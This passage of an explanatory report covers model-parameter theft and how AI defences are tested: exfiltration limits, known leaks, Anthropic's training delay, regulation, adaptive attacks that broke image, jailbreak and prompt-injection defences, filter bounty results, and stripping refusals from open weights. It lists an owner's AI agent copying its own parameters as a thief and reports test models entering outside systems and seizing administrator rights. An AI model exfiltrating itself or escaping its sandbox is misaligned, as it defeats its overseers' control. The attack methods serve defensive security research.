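Separate limits for each group of machines work better. If 1,000 groups share the work, each sends out about 2.7 gigabytes a day, so a daily limit of 10 gigabytes per group leaves 7.3 gigabytes that an intruder could use. An intruder in one group would need about 136 days to steal the uncompressed file, but an intruder in 100 groups would need less than a day and a half. The result depends heavily on how the owner arranges the machines, which may be partly why RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some called them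 incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

A delay helps only if someone notices the theft in time. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent groups, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years.

### Known leaks

RAND cites two leaks of advanced models. In 2023 somebody posted a link to LLaMA's parameters on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked copy of Miqu was compressed, so compression is a practical problem for limits on outgoing data. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into the developer's machines.

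No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's parameters appears to have become public since then. The best-known cases of AI espionage involve other secrets. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. The New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding began copying them in May 2022, and Google discovered the copying in December 2023.

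The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that parameters are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by the most capable states. A spy who steals a model to use it secretly also has no reason to post it online.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

Better security can also delay a model's development. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against parameter theft. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) The company did not say which model was delayed or when, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training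 by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

Five weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), gave a fuller account of a delay. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the parameters and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei presents the delay as one of the company's voluntary steps towards the laws he proposes, and says the company was not responding to a security incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

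These are probably the same delay, but the public accounts don't prove it. Both concern the pre-training of a new model and give the security of the parameters as a reason, and six weeks is "more than a month". If Anthropic had postponed two training runs for this reason, Amodei would have had a strong motive to mention both. But the company described its delay in the past tense before November had begun, which could refer to a decision already made about a run planned for November or to an earlier delay that was already over. The reports on the prospectus also don't mention alignment as a reason. It is safer to count one delay than two until Anthropic clarifies the matter.

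Some news reports also confused the training delay with a delayed release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a pause in releasing the latest model. But the essay discusses releases separately. Anthropic held back some launches until it had improved the software that detects misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

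The delay costs Anthropic money, though nobody outside the company can calculate how much. For the invented developer, each month of lead was worth $110 million, so losing six weeks would cost about $150 million. Amodei expects Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. He may also extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to alignment, security and related work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

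The announcement didn't alarm investors, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market next opened. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Even if the delay was as costly as Amodei says, it is mixed evidence of a safety motive, because better protection against theft also protects the product Anthropic sells.

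### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware behind them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply. Signatories must define which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing, much like the attackers in SL3. The code's measures include a register of every copy of the parameters, encryption and background checks on staff. Signatories must report a serious breach, such as a theft of parameters, within five days of learning about it.

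The code exempts a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. Since the best open-weight models trail the closed leaders by between three and ten months, a closed model could qualify for this exemption within a year of launch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased parameters from theft and tampering. The law sets no minimum level of security. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a theft of parameters counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft before then has no duty under this rule to report it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is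 small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

### Entering theft in a threat model

An owner should assess the risk of theft separately for each kind of thief, because the thief's purpose affects how soon the owner is likely to discover the theft.

| Who takes the parameters | What they probably do with them | How the owner might find out |
|---|---|---|
| A customer or partner with a copy | Post them online | From the post, within days |
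| A criminal group | Demand a ransom or sell them | From the demand or the sale |
| An employee leaving for a competitor | Help the competitor's research | From access logs, perhaps a year later |
| A foreign intelligence agency | Use them in secret | Perhaps never |
| The owner's own AI agent | Run a copy of itself elsewhere | From unusual network traffic |

The last row is newer than the others. Radar Digital reports that four of Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems during security tests because a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. The unauthorised sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours, and in one of them a model used a stored password to gain administrator privileges. Anthropic found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape human oversight, and the incidents didn't involve theft of parameters. But an agent with the same skills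 and access to its own parameters would be an insider. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, it could send out about 14 gigabytes in 34 hours, or 1.4% of the file in the example.

To estimate how likely a theft is, the owner has to consider repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

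If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and there are 20 attempts a year, the risk of theft is 18% in one year and 33% over two. Nobody knows these values for a real company, so the owner should run the calculation with several. RAND also warns against using the full price of an attack to judge whether a state would be interested. A state may already have the tools and staff from earlier operations, so one more attack costs it relatively little.

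The owner can then add dates to the threat model. For the hosted chatbot described earlier, the entry for parameters might be "none" for ordinary customers and "all, from six months after launch, without our knowledge" for a foreign intelligence agency. The company should review the entry whenever it gives a new partner a copy of the parameters, because the Mistral leak, and apparently the LLaMA leak, came from someone the developer had trusted with a copy.

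## Testing a defence against an informed attacker

An owner who plans for the possible theft of a model's parameters needs to know whether the model's defences would still work after a theft. The inventors of a defence usually test it themselves, and their results often look excellent. Then other researchers study how the defence works and design an attack that defeats it. This happened repeatedly with image classifiers between 2016 and 2020, and again with language models in 2025.

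### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation as a defence against adversarial examples. The owner trains one network, uses it to relabel the training images, and trains a second network of the same design on the new labels, so no competitor's model is copied. The new labels are probabilities, so the label for a handwritten digit might be 60% "7" and 40% "1". The inventors hoped that the second network would react less sharply to small changes in an image.

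The method depends on a setting called the temperature, T. A classifier gives each class a logit, z, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum covers all the classes. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The owner trains both networks at a high temperature, such as 100, and sets it back to 1 before using the second network.

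In the inventors' tests, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The gradients the attacks relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The test looked demanding because the inventors had assumed an attacker with access to the trained network.

Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reported that a slightly modified standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits. Their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explained why earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times as large, which cancels the division by T. When the owner sets the temperature back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down, so the probabilities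 of the wrong classes become so small that the computer usually rounds them to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

To see why this protects so little, suppose the spam filter reports the probability that an email is spam, and its owner multiplies all three weights by 100.

| Extra "meetings" | Original score | Reported probability | Score with weights × 100 | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
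| 0 | 5 | 99.3% | 500 | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 95.3% | 300 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 100 | 100% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | −100 | 0% |

With the original weights, the spammer can watch the probability fall. With the larger ones, the first two "meetings" seem to have no effect, and a spammer who relies on the probability might give up. But three "meetings" get the email past either filter. A spammer who knows about the multiplication can divide the scores by 100 to undo it.

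Carlini and Wagner got around the problem by using the logits instead of the probabilities. Their attacks succeeded on every digit and photograph they tried, and needed only slightly larger changes than attacks on an undefended network. In the original tests, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the attack success rate on digits from 91% to 0.5%. Against the new attacks, the temperature had no measurable effect on how much an image had to change.

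They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They used an ordinary network to prepare adversarial examples that it misclassified with high confidence, and nearly all of these fooled the defended network too. An attacker with a surrogate model could do the same. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledged both weaknesses and proposed a revised version, which they tested only on handwritten digits.

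In the original test, the attacker had the parameters but used an attack that some of the same researchers had developed earlier for undefended networks. It was a white-box test by most definitions, but the attacker didn't use any knowledge of the defence.

### Masked gradients

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides or destroys the gradients that attackers use but leaves the adversarial examples in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand white-box attackers, though without mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly under the threat model in each paper.

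Some of the defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as sorting colour values into coarse levels. The researchers ran that step normally but treated it as a smooth one when they calculated the gradient. Other defences altered each image at random, which changed the gradient every time, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. A few passed the image through such a long series of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful, and the researchers found ways to avoid calculating it through the whole series.

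The table shows how many images some of the defended classifiers still got right under attack. The defences faced different images and limits, so the rows are not comparable.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse colour levels | 50% | 0% |
| Coarse colour levels plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
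| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of random resizing had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The extra defence in the second row did harm, since adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy in the re-test. The re-test did not disprove the claims made by the inventors of adversarial training.

The original results for that row already contained a warning sign. A white-box attack had left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples prepared on another model had reduced it to 67%. An attacker who has the parameters can always ignore them and use the other model's examples, so full knowledge can't really be a handicap, and the white-box attack must have been a poor one.

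### Thirteen defences that had passed informed tests

In 2017 researchers tested hardly any new defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with the defence in mind. By 2020 they tested nearly all new defences this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences to see whether the better tests had produced better defences. They broke all thirteen, at least in part. They sent their results to the inventors, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

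One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, which makes the network's output jump, so the gradient is useless beyond a very short distance. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 50% accuracy in its inventors' tests against attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% with an attack of 100 steps, averaging over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step to smooth out the jumps.

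*The Odds are Odd* describes another defence, which adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift suspiciously. The paper reported that the defence detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. The re-test used images whose logits resembled those of an ordinary picture from another class, and the defence detected none of them. A third defence was erratic and misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the image until it was misclassified.

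The inventors of these defences had often tested them with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single method would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test. They also said that some of the ideas might still have value, if a strong enough test could show it.

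### Watching for similar queries

Some defences try to detect an attack in progress instead of changing the model. Many black-box attacks send long runs of almost identical images, which ordinary customers seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the first defence of this kind, which uses a second network to compare each query with earlier ones. It is "stateful" because the service remembers past queries. The defence easily detected the best black-box attacks of the time.

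A defence that looks for runs of similar queries is useful only against attackers who have neither the model's parameters nor a good surrogate model. Someone who has the parameters can do all the trial and error on their own computer, then send the service one finished image. Someone with a good surrogate can do nearly the same. Neither sends a run of similar queries. An owner can still claim that the defence hinders attackers who need many queries, but must state that limit.

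Even the limited claim was weaker than it looked. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports tests of four such defences, including Blacklight, which takes a kind of fingerprint of each image and rejects close matches. The attackers did not have the model's parameters, but they probed each defence and adapted their queries to it. Before this adaptation, the success rate against the best defence was close to zero. The adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four, with a practical number of queries.

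Part of the difficulty is deciding how similar images must be to raise an alarm. A strict definition lets attackers through if they vary their images a little more, but loosening it flags innocent customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) adds a second signal, the way the model's probabilities change over the course of an attack. In its tests on mixtures of ordinary and malicious queries, its method detected every attack, compared with 97% for earlier methods, and cut the false alarm rate from 42% to 6%.

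Even a 6% false-alarm rate would be a lot in practice. If a service had 10,000 customers, ten of them attackers, and the same rates applied to customers, the new method would flag all ten attackers and about 600 innocent people. The earlier methods would flag about 4,200. The owner could hardly close all the flagged accounts, but might slow them down or look at them more closely.

### Twelve language-model defences

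Developers of language models faced the same problem, but many of them tested their defences less well than image researchers had. They often used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack not adjusted to the defence. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published new tests of twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Several of these researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the group later presented the paper at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

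Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its owner's rules. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make an AI agent act against its user. The defences work in four ways.

- Prompting. The owner adds instructions or markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text.
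- Training. The owner trains the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering. A second model checks what goes in or comes out.
- Secret checks. The defence gives the model a hidden task and looks for signs that something has interfered with it.

The researchers defined three levels of access. White-box attackers had the parameters and gradients, a second group could see the model's scores, and a third could see only its final output. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or a search through possible wordings, and the researchers also ran a contest for human attackers.

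Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which relies on training, rose from 2% to 96%. Two other defences based on training, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed every time. The original paper on Data Sentinel, a secret check, had reported that the check missed almost no attacks. The new attacks got past it and diverted the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

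The clearest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against two models, first with a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo and then with the automated search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
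| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so testing with it alone could give any defence a perfect score on that model. Some defences did help against the search. Spotlighting lowered its success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but made almost no difference on Gemini. Each figure comes from about 80 cases, so differences of a few points mean little.

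PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A filter that blocked everything would pass every security test, so a report on a defence should also include how well the system still performs its ordinary tasks.

MELON gives the best measure of how much the attacker's knowledge helped. This defence runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs, which works best if attackers don't know about the second request. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search raised this to 76% without any knowledge of MELON, and to 95% with exact knowledge of how it works. Searching therefore added 53 points, and knowing how MELON works added another 19.

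Nasr and colleagues did not show that every possible defence fails, because they did not test designs in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks would have failed against these designs in most cases, since hidden instructions can't change a plan that already exists. However, these designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

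### More access does not guarantee a stronger test

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could see the agent's reasoning and actions. The search sometimes received more information, such as a filter's confidence score after each attempt.

The people and the search attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them, using up to 800 queries on each. The comparison is a little unfair to the search, because it sets a single run against the attempts of many people. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Skilled people can therefore beat an automated attack that has more information, but most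 people probably won't.

The same thing happened between automated methods. Against RPO, a prompting defence, the attack with access to gradients succeeded 96% of the time, and the reinforcement learning attack, which needed only the model's scores, succeeded 98%. Gradients are less useful for text than for images because an attacker can't change a word gradually. One well-known gradient attack on language models uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to work out a 20-token addition.

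A test measures only what a particular team managed to do with its access. A developer may learn less by giving testers the parameters and one standard gradient program than by giving a few experts a week to attack the model through a chat window. These results date from 2025, and automated attackers may have caught up with human ones since.

### Whether such attackers are too strong

A provider could object that no ordinary criminal has 500 helpers, a prize fund, unlimited computing power and a full description of the defence, and that the new tests therefore measure how well a defence works against attacks that will never happen in practice.

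Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers routinely assume a capable attacker who knows the design. Ciphers also rely on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking a good one would take more than anyone has. A defence that an attacker can break with a day's work on rented machines doesn't offer that security.

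The attacks also needed fewer queries than the objection suggests. When the search succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, it typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The fictional company with the hosted chatbot allows each account 200 queries a day, so one account could send that many within its daily limit. A real attacker might need more, because a service can hide some of the feedback that the search received.

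The objection is stronger for attackers who don't persist. In the contest, 11.1% of attempts on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence, but only 0.4% did with MELON. That is a big improvement against someone who tries only once. But if each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The contest rates are rough, since people's skill and effort varied, and some defended models did worse than undefended ones.

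*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* takes the stricter view that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That standard suits a claim that a defence can't be broken. But an owner deciding what to install can reasonably care whether an attack takes one attempt or several hundred, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. The owner shouldn't advertise such a filter as protection against determined attackers, though.

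### Signs of a weak test

A reader can often spot a weak test from the published results. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists five signs that an attack failed because the defence masked its gradients.

- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack that takes one large step does better than one that takes many small steps.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
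- Allowing bigger changes to the image doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. It could then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so it should always succeed.

Some developers have treated this list as a test to pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that it misses some masked gradients and are particularly concerned about defences that add random noise. Any of the five signs is a good reason to distrust a result, but their absence doesn't prove that the defence works.

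A test of a language model is also weak if it uses only attacks that the developers knew about when they built the defence, particularly if they trained the model on them. Automatic grading can mislead too. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking software sometimes learned to get high marks from the grading program without achieving anything, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

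### The order of a sound test

An owner can avoid most of these problems by doing things in the right order.

1. State the knowledge assumed. Fill in the seven-entry list before anyone starts attacking, and turn the claim into something that a test could disprove. "Our filter is robust" can't be tested. "Our filter stops 90% of these 100 requests when the attacker knows its design and has 200 queries for each" can. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends that the attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries.
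2. Disclose the defence to the testers. Finish it first, then hand over the design, the code and the settings, apart from anything the threat model explicitly keeps secret. If the owner changes the defence after seeing the results, the testers need to design new attacks for the new version.
3. Set the budget. Specify the queries, computing power, people and time, and continue until more effort stops helping. A very small budget can make anything look safe. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker reads each reply before it tries again. When they counted only the first attempt, the success rate was 0% to 1%.
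4. Try several kinds of attack. Use gradients if the testers have them, as well as methods that don't need gradients, examples from a surrogate, and skilled people. Simple attacks on the weakest part of the defence are a good place to start, because it is easier to see why they fail.
5. Report the results by level of knowledge. A defence that fails against a white-box attacker may still stop a weaker one. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) asks exactly this about nine defences, and varies the strength of the black-box attacker.

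The fourth step also affects how the owner should count successes. Suppose one attack works on requests 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on requests 31 to 70. Each has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 70. The owner should report 70%, since real attackers can choose whichever method works.

The fictional company might test its chatbot's output filter on 100 dangerous requests and publish a table like this one. All the figures are invented.

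| What the testers knew | Known attacks | Automated search | Skilled people | At least one method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a filter exists | 2 | 18 | 31 | 38 |
| The filter's design and cut-off score | 2 | 35 | 44 | 57 |
| The filter's parameters as well | 2 | 52 | 47 | 71 |

A company that ran only the tests in the first column could announce that its filter stops 98% of attacks. In the last column, 38 of the 100 requests get through even if the company keeps its secrets, and a leak of the design would let through 19 more. If the figures in the bottom row had been lower than those in the row above, the company should have suspected a problem with the testers' methods before crediting the filter.

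## Comparing safeguards when a model is hosted, stolen or published

The fictional company tested its output filter by sending 100 dangerous requests to its own service. Anyone who runs the chatbot on another computer can leave out the filter, and then the test results don't apply to that copy. Evaluators therefore need to know where a model runs and who controls the machine to judge how safe it is.

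An owner who publishes a model chooses the version and can prepare it for release, but a thief takes whatever version is on the servers. Some developers keep versions that never refuse a request, to use in their own research. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one at Anthropic to write examples of harmful answers. A thief who stole such a version would have no refusals to remove. However, a theft may give the model to only a few people, while publication makes it available to everybody.

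### What each safeguard relies on

Account checks and query limits work only if attackers have to go through the owner's service. Even then they appear imperfect, since Anthropic counted almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in a single distillation campaign. For a published model, the nearest substitute is a licence that forbids harmful uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

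Input and output filters are separate programs that also run on the owner's machines. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that developers can't control what goes into or comes out of a model that people run themselves.

The other three safeguards are part of the model, so a thief or downloader gets them along with the parameters. Refusal training leaves the model's dangerous knowledge in place. Removing dangerous documents from the training data is meant to stop the model from learning it. Tamper-resistance training is meant to make the parameters hard to retrain for harmful purposes.

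| Safeguard | What it assumes about the attacker | Hosted | Stolen | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Account checks and query limits** | Can't reach the model except through the owner's service | Slow attackers down, less so if they have many accounts | No effect on the thief's copy | No effect |
| **Input and output filters** | Can't run the model without the filter, and doesn't know the filter's parameters | Strong in tests, but not perfect | No effect on the thief's copy | Users can leave them out |
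| **Refusal training** | Can't change the parameters | Stops simple requests, but jailbreaks often work | Removable, and some versions never had it | Removable |
| **Removal of dangerous training data** | Doesn't have the missing knowledge and can't supply it | Works, at some cost to legitimate experts | Still works in part, if the owner used it | Still works in part |
| **Tamper-resistance training** | Can change the parameters, but only by certain methods and with limited effort | Matters mainly if the owner sells fine-tuning | May delay the thief | May delay attackers, but has done badly in re-tests |

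### Filters on a hosted model

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed tests of filters for a hosted model. Its system, Constitutional Classifiers, originally had two filters. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the model mid-sentence. The researchers trained both on examples that language models had written from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

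The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues focused on these because an amateur trying to make a weapon would need correct answers about many steps and couldn't tell whether an answer was wrong.

A bounty programme invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence, and an estimated 183 took an active part. Participants had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. They knew the general design of the defence but had no access to its parameters or the model's. After a first submission, they usually learned which answers had counted and could try once more. A grading program compared each answer with those of a model that never refuses.

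The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this, by the researchers' estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail that the unrestricted model gave. When the researchers required full detail, the most successful participant answered six of the ten questions across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but its author had benefited from a fault in the service, which sometimes kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged it.

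However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so nobody could have used it commercially. The researchers then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted subjects, and tested it automatically on attempts to get information about chemical weapons. The model refused 14% of these attempts without the filters and over 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Combining these figures with the result of the bounty programme would be misleading, because participants attacked only the prototype.

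Anthropic's next system did much better on both counts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found ways to make an answer look harmless to a filter that didn't check the question. The new filters assess the question and answer together. To limit the computation required, a very small classifier called a probe examines the model's internal calculations during every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

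| | 2025 prototype | 2025 cheaper version | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Over 3,000 hours of attacks by people | Automated attacks | About 1,736 hours of attacks by people |
| **Result** | No report answered all ten questions in half detail | Over 95% of attempts refused | One serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts; no attack answered all eight questions in half detail |
| **Refusals of ordinary traffic** | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 0.05% |
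| **Added computing cost** | Higher than for the cheaper version | 23.7% of the cost of running the model | 3.5% of what the previous generation of filters added |

The last two figures in the bottom row have different baselines. If the previous generation added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the 2026 system would add less than 1%, though this is a rough estimate. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the share of requests wrongly refused could be lower than 0.05%.

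The study found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, but this rate doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success, because attackers learn from their failures. The person who found the flaw took about 30 hours. An intermediate version of the system withstood every universal attack in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme then broke it with a lot of effort and automated tools. A government-backed team might well break the final version too. Anthropic's own staff ran the study, although they say British and American government institutes and FAR.AI also tested various versions.

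Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguising attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. A thief with a copy of the parameters can ask questions plainly and get the model's best answers. They don't have to run the probe or the larger classifier, so the results of the 1,736 hours of testing don't apply to the stolen copy.

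### What remains when refusals are gone

OpenAI had to consider a different attacker before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of this attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to train a similar model from scratch.

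The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its other abilities. Its original training to refuse therefore gave almost no protection against this attacker, and the risk depended on how capable the model could become. To test that, they trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking exercises.

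They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. On four internal biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall. It did no better than o3 at hacking, and neither model could break into the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach the High level in either field.

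The researchers also found that other open-weight models already scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They hadn't retrained those models, and retraining could probably have raised their scores, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But the researchers list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did, including their small training sets and simple tools. They also warn that many releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together make dangerous abilities available to everyone.

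OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss by the limits of the model's abilities, since its refusals had failed completely. The owner of a stronger closed model couldn't rely on the same argument if the model were stolen. The argument was also based on what attackers could do with gpt-oss in 2025, and future attackers may have better tools to use with the same parameters.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

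Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in it, so an attacker who removes the refusals can get at that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from learning it in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of their data and others after removing documents that might help with biological weapons. One filter, used in the main stage of training, removed every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. Another, used in the last stage, added a classifier to keep harmless documents that contained such terms. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

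The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

This is a good result, but the attack was modest. Each run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or around $100 at an illustrative $3 per processor per hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend 10,000 times as much. The models also had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. The researchers stopped improving the unfiltered model when it answered 50% of the questions in a test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%.

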